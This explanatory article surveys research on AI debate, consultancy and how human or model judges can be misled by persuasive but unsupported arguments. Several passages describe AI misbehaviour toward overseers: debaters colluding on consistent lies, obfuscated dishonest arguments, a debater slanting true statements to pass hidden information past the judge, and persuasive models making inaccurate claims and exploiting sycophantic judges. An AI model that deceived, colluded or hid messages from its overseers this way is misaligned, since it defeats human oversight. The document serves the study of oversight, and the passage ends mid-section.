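# How judges detect persuasive but weakly grounded arguments in AI debate and oversight

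## Persuasive arguments, supported arguments and the work of a judge

A weakly grounded argument may be internally consistent, but the available evidence does not support its key claims. Such arguments matter in artificial intelligence because several methods of supervising AI systems end with a judge, either a person or another AI model, who reads what a system has argued and decides which answer is right. The best known is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer. Both belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor could not do or check alone. A judge who accepts an argument because it reads well defeats the purpose of supervision, and if the verdict is also used to train the system, each mistaken approval rewards the system for producing such arguments.

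### Consistency, support and persuasiveness

An argument's consistency, support and persuasiveness are easy to confuse. An argument is consistent if its claims do not contradict each other, which a reader can check from the text alone. It is supported if evidence outside the argument backs its claims, so the reader has to look beyond the text to check. It is persuasive if judges accept it, which depends on the judges as much as on the argument.

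The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives an example of an argument that is consistent but unsupported. In 2015 the dietician Cristina Sutter criticised people who believed that garcinia cambogia was a miracle weight-loss pill because the television personality Dr. Oz had said so. Adding their unstated premise, "If Dr. Oz says this, it must be true", makes the argument deductively valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be too. No part of the argument contradicts another, but it fails because nothing supports the added premise, and rereading the argument would not reveal that.

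An experiment on how people read charts found that evidence can persuade people of a claim it doesn't support. *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020) reports that 46% of 200 participants agreed that a scatterplot implied a causal relationship because it showed a correlation. Only 8.5% objected that correlation is not causation. The chart was good evidence of a correlation, but those who agreed treated it as evidence of causation too. A written warning weakened this tendency, but the average response still leaned towards a causal reading.

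A well-supported argument can also fail to persuade. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way of training AI systems, raises this worry. Suppose one debater, Alice, opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Her opponent, Bob, may have a sound refutation but still lose, because both debaters accept its premises and the judge does not.

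Unlike support, persuasiveness also varies from judge to judge. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models' judgments of persuasive arguments with records of whether people had changed their minds, and found only slight agreement for every model tested. The models gave more weight to topical overlap and signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. The same argument, with the same evidence, can therefore persuade a model but not a person.

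### The bus-lane argument

An invented example will serve to try out methods of checking and scoring. A speaker credits a new bus lane with a 12% fall in a city's asthma admissions, and makes four claims:

1. The lane opened in March.
2. Asthma admissions fell 12% by December.
3. Traffic fumes trigger asthma.
4. The lane cut fumes.

The judge's evidence file supports the opening date, the fall in admissions and the link between fumes and asthma, but has nothing on whether the lane cut fumes. The speaker does not mention that admissions also fell 11% over the same months in nearby cities without such a lane.

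The four claims are consistent, and the argument is probably persuasive. It has a date, a precise figure and a familiar mechanism, and a judge who spot-checked it would most likely pick a claim that the file confirms. But the whole causal story depends on the claim that the lane cut fumes, which is the only one without evidence. The lane may well have cut fumes, so the judge should find that the claim is unsupported rather than false.

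A practised speaker could cover the gap with what Będkowski and Rogowska (2024), in *Systemic Means of Persuasion and Argument Evaluation*, call an "assuring" expression, which indicates that reasons exist without giving them. One of their examples is "Doctors agree that smoking causes cancer". They contrast it with "Smoking causes cancer because doctors agree that it does", in which the speaker openly gives the doctors' agreement as a reason and so invites the listener to examine it. "Transport experts agree that the lane cut fumes" would work like the first example. Będkowski and Rogowska point out that such phrases are often honest, and the experts may have excellent measurements, but the judge still has not seen any.

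### Judging work one cannot redo

The bus-lane judge can at least open the file, but a judge overseeing a capable AI system often cannot repeat the work and may not know enough to see what is missing. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent has to make many decisions that each have several plausible options, and meet some requirements that nobody wrote down. For example, it should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build its analysis on the most surprising one. A paper produced that way could still be consistent throughout, with every reported number correct. Even an expert would struggle to judge the full output directly, and a less expert judge has to rely largely on what the agent says about its own work.

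Irving and colleagues start from what a human supervisor can do. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour and a system can imitate it. For others, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success, as when a robot does a backflip. In harder tasks, the person sees the answer, and even an explanation of it, but cannot tell whether it is right because any flaw is too subtle to spot. A second system could point out the flaw, but its claim may also be mistaken, and then somebody has to point that out.

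### Consultancy and debate

In its simplest form, consultancy gives one system a question and an answer to argue for. The system makes its case, the judge may question it, and the judge decides. Everything the judge learns comes from a party with a stake in the verdict. A consultant arguing for the bus lane has no reason to mention the nearby cities, so a judge who does not think to ask about them will not hear of them.

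Debate adds an opponent who gains by pointing out an argument's weaknesses. In Irving and colleagues' version, two AI systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, though Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest. They rejected the idea because, without an independent definition of honesty, the debaters could collude on statements that "sound consistent but are both lies".

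"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would have chosen Bali without remembering the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. The debate therefore ends when one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels certain.

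The proposal depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," though they add that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They illustrate the reasoning with an example about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes up to a million. She must also say how many are in the lower half, which fixes her figure for the upper half, and at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Bob names a half with an error, and Alice must then split that half in the same way. Alice has to defend a false count at every step, while Bob only has to point out where the error is. After about twenty rounds, they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime. The judge needs only to add, subtract and test that number, and can therefore settle a dispute over a count that the judge could not have made.

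Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. They replace the human with a procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, *H* can solve the problems in the class P. If one system supplies an answer *x* to a question *q* and *H* checks it, the condition is that *H* accepts some *x*, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), which gives the larger class NP. Consultancy resembles this case. If an opponent may raise any objection *y*, the condition becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), so Alice needs an answer that *H* accepts whatever the objection. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal debate solves every problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The result assumes debaters with unlimited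 computing power, and Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its nonzero pixels, and with six random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters then saw the whole image, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and took turns revealing pixels. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. With six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar won if any of the nine possible false digits succeeded. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest debater won 85.2% of the time.

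Those figures come from games in which the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When the liar could leave the choice open, the honest win rate dropped to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Holding a liar to one consistent story therefore helps the judge considerably, although a consistent story can still be false. The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, which kept the honest debater from refuting an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink. The bus-lane judge is in a similar position as long as nobody can produce the missing fume measurements or the figures from elsewhere.

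Debaters who argue in ordinary language, rather than by revealing pixels, can misdescribe the evidence as well as select it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early theoretical reply, warned that in some debates a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer. Later experiments on whether debate helps judges have given mixed results, and Li and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments, dishonest arguments that an opponent cannot efficiently refute, as a major obstacle for the theory. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) dropped the 2018 rule that a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. That rule makes sense if lies are easier to refute than the truth, because optimal debaters would then never lie.

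Even when the verdict is correct, the winning debater may have used the debate to serve another aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different sets of true statements can win the same debate, so a debater can choose the set that serves that aim. An opponent of the bus-lane argument, for example, might deserve to win but pick the true facts that leave the judge with the lowest opinion of the city's transport office. In their mathematical model, a debater slants its reports slightly to convey information about something other than the question being debated. Small slants did not affect who won, but the total information conveyed could grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

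### What counts as a well-supported argument

Debate and consultancy determine who speaks to the judge but not what the judge should look for. The usual standard comes from informal logic, the study of reasoning in everyday settings such as public discussion, law and medicine. In their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed that a good argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a premise as acceptable if it is true or reasonable to accept on some other ground, and as relevant if it gives the conclusion any support. Premises are sufficient if together they give enough support to warrant accepting the conclusion. About thirty years later, Blair revisited these criteria in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* and concluded that they still have a place, though in much-modified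 roles.

Before applying the test, the judge has to write out the argument as premises and a conclusion, including any unstated premises. In the bus-lane argument, the unstated premise is that nothing else would have lowered admissions by about as much. All the premises are relevant, but the claim that the lane cut fumes fails on acceptability because the file has no evidence for it. The argument also fails on sufficiency. If admissions would have fallen by about 11% anyway, the lane can explain only about one percentage point of the drop, even if somebody measured the air and found it cleaner.

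Informal logicians allow that, when the aim is to persuade, an acceptable premise may also have to be one that the audience accepts. If a judge of an AI system used only that test, they would be measuring persuasiveness. For oversight, whether a premise is acceptable has to depend on the evidence for it.

Critical questions make the test more specific. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common patterns of argument, which they called argumentation schemes, and listed questions about the usual weak points of each. In a passage quoted in *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010), Walton explains that accepting the premises of such an argument gives a good reason to accept the conclusion, but not uncritically. The scheme for an appeal to authority has six questions, including whether the source is an authority on the subject, whether other experts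 agree, and whether the assertion is based on evidence. A judge who takes an AI system's word for something is relying on an argument of this form, and can ask the same questions about it.

The bus-lane speaker argues from correlation to cause. Demollin (2021), in *The argument from correlation to cause in science communication*, lists what a correlation between A and B may reflect: A causes B, B causes A, a common cause produces both, or there is no real connection. An arguer who claims that A causes B should show that a causal link is plausible and rule out the other explanations. Reverse causation is easy to dismiss because a fall in admissions by December could not have caused a lane to open in March. A common cause is possible but far-fetched, since it would have to explain both the lane and the fall. Coincidence is the serious alternative. Something may have lowered admissions across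 the whole region while the lane happened to be new, and the figures from the nearby cities support this explanation.

*TRACE* (2026), a proposed scheme for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, treats critical questions as a low-effort conversational substitute for formal causal tests. For instance, asking whether a third factor is at work corresponds to a statistician's check for confounders. Language models can now write these questions too, and *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition on generating them. A well-chosen question helps the judge decide which evidence to ask for, such as the air measurements, but someone still has to find it.

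## What leads people and models to accept unsupported arguments

Judges have to reach a verdict even if they lack the evidence for a key claim or never look for it. In experiments, people tend to agree more with arguments that contain more claims, whether or not the claims are accurate. Some language models also favour the side that makes more points, and many of them change some verdicts when the two sides swap places.

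### The number of claims

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

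The strongest human persuaders in that experiment were 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, but the AI systems moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three later came back for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

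The debaters could not match the AI's speed. On average they took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a condition that held the AI to about the debaters' message length and pace. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

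That experiment shows that volume matters, but it can't separate the effects of length, speed and number of claims because the restriction reduced all three. Other results suggest that the number of claims was responsible. Under the restriction, participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of feeling understood fell by about 7. In a statistical model that included both claims and words, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. These correlations don't establish that making more claims caused the greater persuasion.

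Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims might persuade more. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is plainly a mistake. It is reasonable to be persuaded by one good argument in a long list, even if the rest is padding.

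However, participants did not seem to check their partners' claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also linked to a feeling of having learned a lot, as strongly as accurate ones were.

The effect extended to donations in the last experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers raised average donations by about 7 pence over the control conversation, and the AI raised them by about 21 pence. In the policy conversations, the AI's effect mostly faded, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. This fading would do little to protect a debate judge, who gives a verdict as soon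 as the arguments end.

### More facts, fewer of them accurate

In an earlier set of experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes when models try to persuade with information. They used 19 language models, 76,977 participants and 707 political issues. They gave the models one of eight instructions at random, so differences in results between instructions were not due to differences between participants.

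The most persuasive instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

Accuracy fell as models made more factual claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate under the information instruction, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. An AI system with web search rated the claims, and its ratings on a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

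The percentages understate the change because GPT-4o also made more claims, with over 25 per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than 10 otherwise. On those figures, a participant would see about two inaccurate claims in a conversation with ten claims, and nine or ten in a conversation with 25. The longer conversation would also contain about twice as many accurate claims. With more claims overall, the participant had less time to check each one.

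Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found some evidence that false claims do not themselves make a model more persuasive. When they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. This was a weak test, though, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all their conditions, they found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasive power once they had accounted for the total number of claims. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion.

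An argument can also be mostly accurate without supporting its conclusion. A fact-checker could confirm three of the four claims in the bus-lane argument. The speaker could raise the share of accurate claims above 90% by adding ten true statements about bus timetables and ticket prices, but the argument would still contain no evidence that the lane cut fumes.

### Suspicion of the speaker

People may become harder to persuade when they know a machine is arguing. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), de Wynter and Yuan collected debates between people and language models, and between pairs of models. They converted the transcripts to audio using two similar voices and played them to three groups of five listeners. Listeners who did not know AI was involved reported changing their minds 62% of the time. The rate was about 34% in the group who knew only that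 at least one speaker was an AI, and about 35% in the group who knew which speakers were AIs.

The gap is large, but the groups are so small that one or two unusually stubborn listeners could account for much of it. By contrast, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that studies so far have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

Even if suspicion lowers agreement, it may not improve judgment. A listener who discounts everything an AI says will also reject its well-supported arguments. The debates covered questions with no right answer, such as whether cats are better than dogs, so we can't tell whether the suspicious listeners judged better or only agreed less. Moreover, in AI oversight the judge usually knows from the start that an AI wrote the argument.

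### Models that cannot agree with themselves

Using a language model to evaluate arguments removes some human weaknesses, such as the lack of time to read, but introduces others. De Wynter and Yuan had four models and five professional annotators answer the same questions about the debate transcripts, including whether a speaker gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant, and whether they made the conclusion more likely. These questions resemble the tests that informal logicians apply to arguments.

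The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The human annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.86. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question. When asked whether a speaker had given any reasons, the models most often answered no, while the annotators usually found some.

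De Wynter and Yuan conclude that language models can persuade without understanding the dialogue. The models that annotated the debates did not take part in them, so the study doesn't show a single system persuading while failing to understand. The models' disagreement with human annotators is also only indirect evidence about their understanding. The four annotating models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1) date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

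Each annotator, human or model, awarded points to individual arguments and also named a winner. Comparing the two is more telling, and it doesn't require treating the human annotators as correct. The humans' choice of winner matched their own points 73% of the time, while the models averaged 55%, with DeepSeek R1 at 35%. If a judge's verdict doesn't follow from its assessment of the arguments, reading that assessment will not explain the verdict.

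### Stronger advocates in court cases

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines how much a skilled advocate can sway a model in legal cases. The study used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so none had an uncontroversial answer. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total, each limited to 300 words. Twenty judge configurations, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side and picked a winner.

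Each advocate appeared on either side of each case at random. If a judge decided on the facts and law alone, any two advocates would therefore win about equally often against each other. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from that even split as

*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins for the two advocates and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, *p*₂ is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. An even split gives 0, and a clean sweep gives 0.5.

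The choice of advocate affected every judge's decisions. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairings, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

GPT-5.1 may simply have made better arguments, which ought to sway a judge, so those figures alone don't show that a good advocate can talk a model into anything. Suttle and Lillis looked for signs that the quality of the arguments mattered in several ways. In one test, two copies of the same advocate argued against each other. One saw a summary of the arguments from the real case, and the other saw only the facts. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, so the content of the arguments had some effect, but it was small, and only one of the eight results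 was statistically significant on its own.

They also compared American and Irish cases, assuming that models know more American law and can better recognise a good argument about it. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the judges were more responsive to the advocate in the American cases. There were only five cases from each country, so some other difference between the cases could explain the result.

Two law graduates each compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100, barely better than chance. Both graduates and the model judges ranked GPT-5.1 highest. The model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The model judges may have responded to something the graduates considered unimportant, or detected a weakness the graduates missed.

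A low score on this measure is also ambiguous. A judge may resist a strong advocate because it has formed its own view, or because it cannot tell good arguments from bad and chooses more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis used two further tests to distinguish these explanations. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, the judge first decided a case without arguments, then saw it again with only an argument for the side it had decided against.

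| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Verdicts that changed when the order changed | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, larger thinking budget | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

The win rates are for advocates who saw only the facts. The Gemini row combines two versions because Google withdrew version 3 before the later tests, which used 3.1. GPT-5-nano was easily swayed by a single argument, and its verdicts often depended on the order, although it looks like the most independent of the four judges in the first column alone. Gemini Pro had almost the same win rate but held to its verdicts in both tests.

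### Order, length, authority and authorship

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an argument because of its place in the sequence. In Suttle and Lillis's reversal test, eight of the 20 judges showed a statistically significant bias, three towards the first party and five towards the second. Mistral Small had the strongest bias, choosing the first party only 35% of the time.

A judge's verdicts can depend on the order of the parties even if it shows no overall preference for the first or second. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning chose the first party 51% of the time, yet 58% of its verdicts changed when the order was reversed. It favoured the first party in some cases and the second in others, and the two tendencies cancelled out. A balanced total therefore doesn't rule out position bias, and checking for it requires running the same case in both orders.

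Some of these changes are random. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its more common answer to a case 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs can disagree up to about 15% of the time, so randomness alone could explain why 11% of its verdicts were different when the order changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common answer 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree at most about 6% of the time, but 18% of its verdicts changed. Order probably did affect Claude's verdicts, although adding arguments may also make verdicts on close cases less stable. Running each case several times with the arguments in the same order would give a better baseline.

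Length bias is a preference for the longer of two arguments when the extra words add nothing of value. It is easy to confuse with a preference for more arguments. Suttle and Lillis's word limit helps to separate the two, because an advocate who made more points had less room for each. Four configurations of the Qwen models and one of GPT-5-nano significantly favoured the side with more arguments, while two of Gemini 3 Pro and one of GPT-5.1 favoured the side with fewer. The other twelve had no significant preference. The argument counts are rough, because two human annotators agreed on the number in only one of 50 texts. To measure length bias, researchers would have to pad an argument without adding a point. A model trained to win the approval of a judge with length bias can learn to pad its answers.

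A judge has authority bias if the mention of an expert, institution or citation makes it more confident when it has no reason to trust that source. Models may be prone to this, since *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* found that they gave more weight to signs of credibility than people did. Law is a poor place to measure the bias because a strong precedent is a legitimate reason to decide a case, and a party that has one is likely to have the stronger position anyway. Either could explain why Suttle and Lillis found, after pooling all the judges, that submissions opening with a precedent did better than those opening with the text of a law. A clean test would attach a real authority to one copy of an argument and an invented one to another, and see whether the judge checks them.

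Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, or that of closely related models. De Wynter and Yuan tried to avoid it by using different models to debate and to judge. But when GPT-4 Turbo, an older relative of GPT-4o, spoke second, GPT-4o named it the winner in 55% of debates, compared with 37% for the human annotators. GPT-4o may have favoured a relative's writing, AI writing in general, or whoever spoke second. The AI always spoke second in those debates, so the figures can't separate these explanations. Separating them would require swapping the speaking order and comparing judges from unrelated model families on the same transcripts.

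Pushback from a user can also change a verdict. In one version of Suttle and Lillis's one-sided test, the judge saw only the case and the opposing argument. In the other, it also saw its own earlier verdict, and the argument came as the user's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget changed its verdict 11% of the time in the first version and 55% in the second. Suttle and Lillis link this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to go along with the user. The GPT models, however, were less likely to change their verdicts when they could see them.

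### Telling a responsive judge from a misled one

A debate is useful only if arguments can change the judge's verdict, so a changed verdict doesn't count against the judge. Researchers can tell whether the change was an improvement only if they know the right answer or present the same evidence in two ways.

With known answers, researchers can put the stronger advocate on the right side in half the cases and on the wrong side in the other half. Suppose three judges produce these invented results:

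| Judge | Right when the stronger advocate is right | Right when the stronger advocate is wrong | Overall accuracy | *p*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 85% | 0.05 |
| B | 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 0.275 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Judge B sides with the better advocate even when that advocate is wrong. Judge C decides by tossing a coin and therefore gets a perfect score for resisting persuasion. Judge A is slightly persuadable but by far the best of the three. Without the right answers, nobody could tell from *p*₂ alone that A is better than C.

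The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues had known answers, whereas Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose cases that had no agreed answer. Participants in the persuasion experiments likewise discussed policies, and moving closer to supporting a policy is not in itself an error. Those experiments could still check the accuracy of individual claims, and people did badly on that measure.

When researchers test judges on questions with known answers, a judge may already know the answer and ignore the arguments, or may reach it for a bad reason. Researchers should therefore also record what the judge believes before the debate starts.

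The other design works even when the right answer is unknown. It changes the wording and keeps the evidence fixed, and then does the reverse. For the bus-lane argument, a researcher could ask a judge how well the evidence file supports the claim that the lane cut fumes, and compare the answer across several versions:

- The speaker adds that "transport experts agree" about the fumes. The answer should stay the same, because the file contains nothing from any expert.
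- The speaker adds ten true facts about bus timetables. The answer should stay the same.
- The opponent speaks first instead of second. The answer should stay the same.
- The speaker's words do not change, but the file now contains air measurements from before and after the lane opened, showing a clear drop in fumes. The answer should change.

The last version, with the added measurements, is essential because a judge who always calls the claim unsupported would pass the first three and fail only this one. It also matters that the researcher asks whether the file supports the claim. If the question were only whether the claim was likely to be true, a judge could reasonably give some weight to the mention of experts, since people who cite experts are sometimes right.

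## Choosing the format: one advocate, two debaters or an answer with a critic

The choice of format affects how much a judge finds out about an argument's weak points before deciding.

### Who speaks and what the judge sees

In most experiments on consultancy, the researchers assign the consultant one of two answers to defend, and it is the right one half the time. The consultant and judge then take turns for several rounds before the judge chooses an answer. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant picks which answer to defend. In both versions, the judge sees only what the consultant shows, so the judge has to find the gap in the bus-lane argument by asking a question that exposes it, such as what the air monitors recorded, rather than one that doesn't, such as when the lane opened.

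In a debate, too, the researchers usually decide who defends which answer. In an open debate, however, one debater defends the answer it would have given on its own, and its opponent defends the other. In a simultaneous debate, the debaters write their speeches for a round without seeing each other's, then read them before the next round. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's speech before replying in the same round. The judge reads the finished transcript and, in an interactive debate, also comments between rounds. An opponent of the bus-lane argument would bring up the missing fume measurements and the nearby cities.

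In the third format, one model proposes an answer, a critic tells the judge what is wrong with it (or, in some versions, that it is right), and the judge decides whether to accept it. This format suits claims that are unsupported rather than false, because the critic does not have to defend a rival answer. In a debate over whether the lane reduced asthma, one side has to argue that it did and the other that it did not, even though the file does not settle the question. A critic can say that the measurements are missing. However, a critic who gains from every successful objection will also object to sound answers, so the judge has to check the objections as well as the answer.

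### Experiments with a hidden text

To test a format, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Many experiments took these questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters read the story, while the judge sees little or none of it and cannot answer from general knowledge.

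In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. All could open the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw both the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts raised accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further.

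Those arguments did not respond to each other, so nobody challenged the false ones. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals. One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's fear of displeasing its masters with damaged passengers, and inferred that such masters were probably bounty hunters. The quotation was real, but the story never mentions bounty hunters, a point made in the rebuttal.

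Even so, the rebuttals did not help overall. Judges who read arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and abstained on the rest. Judges who had only the excerpts and a limited time with the story were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the scoring to favor abstaining below 75% confidence, the two groups' error rates were nearly identical.

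*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* hid the story from the judge completely and got a better result. Most of its debaters came from New York University's debate team. They wrote their opening speeches simultaneously and then took turns. Each speech had up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of certified quotation. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

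log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. For a judge who has given the right answer 70%, another round pays only if it raises that figure above about 72.5%.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed less of the story. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The most common problem in debates was the honest debater's poor use of the evidence, which contributed to 46% of the errors. Some of the gap between the formats may be due to a change in participants, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, when the group had changed.

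Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was unconvincing as a consultant for the wrong answer. Judges were right in 87% of those consultancies, but in only 74% of the ones where it defended the right answer.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a gain with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote their speeches at the same time.

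| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

These gains conflict with the earlier null results less than they seem to, because the baselines were different. The unaided judges in the table saw only the question and two answers, while judges who read no arguments in the 2022 experiments still had excerpts and some time with the story. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the evidence debaters reveal rather than from their arguments. In a separate test by Khan and colleagues, model judges did better with checked quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments.

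### Why persuasion helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were by using different models and different numbers of drafts. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive but less accurate when consultants were.

Some arithmetic explains the result for consultancy. Let *c* be the share of judges persuaded by consultants who defend the right answer, and *w* the share persuaded by consultants who defend the wrong one. As each kind makes up half of the cases,

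accuracy = ½[*c* + (1 − *w*)] = ½ + ½(*c* − *w*)

If *c* is 80% and *w* is 40%, the judge is right 70% of the time. If better speeches raise *c* to 90% and *w* to 70%, accuracy drops to 60%. If consultants always persuaded the judge, accuracy would be 50%. In the experiment, extra drafts helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

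In a debate between two copies of a model, both sides become more persuasive together, and the verdict depends on the difference between them. Khan and colleagues rated each debater with the Elo system used in chess, once for defending right answers (*E*_C) and once for defending wrong ones (*E*_I). The honest debater's predicted chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_I − *E*_C)/400))

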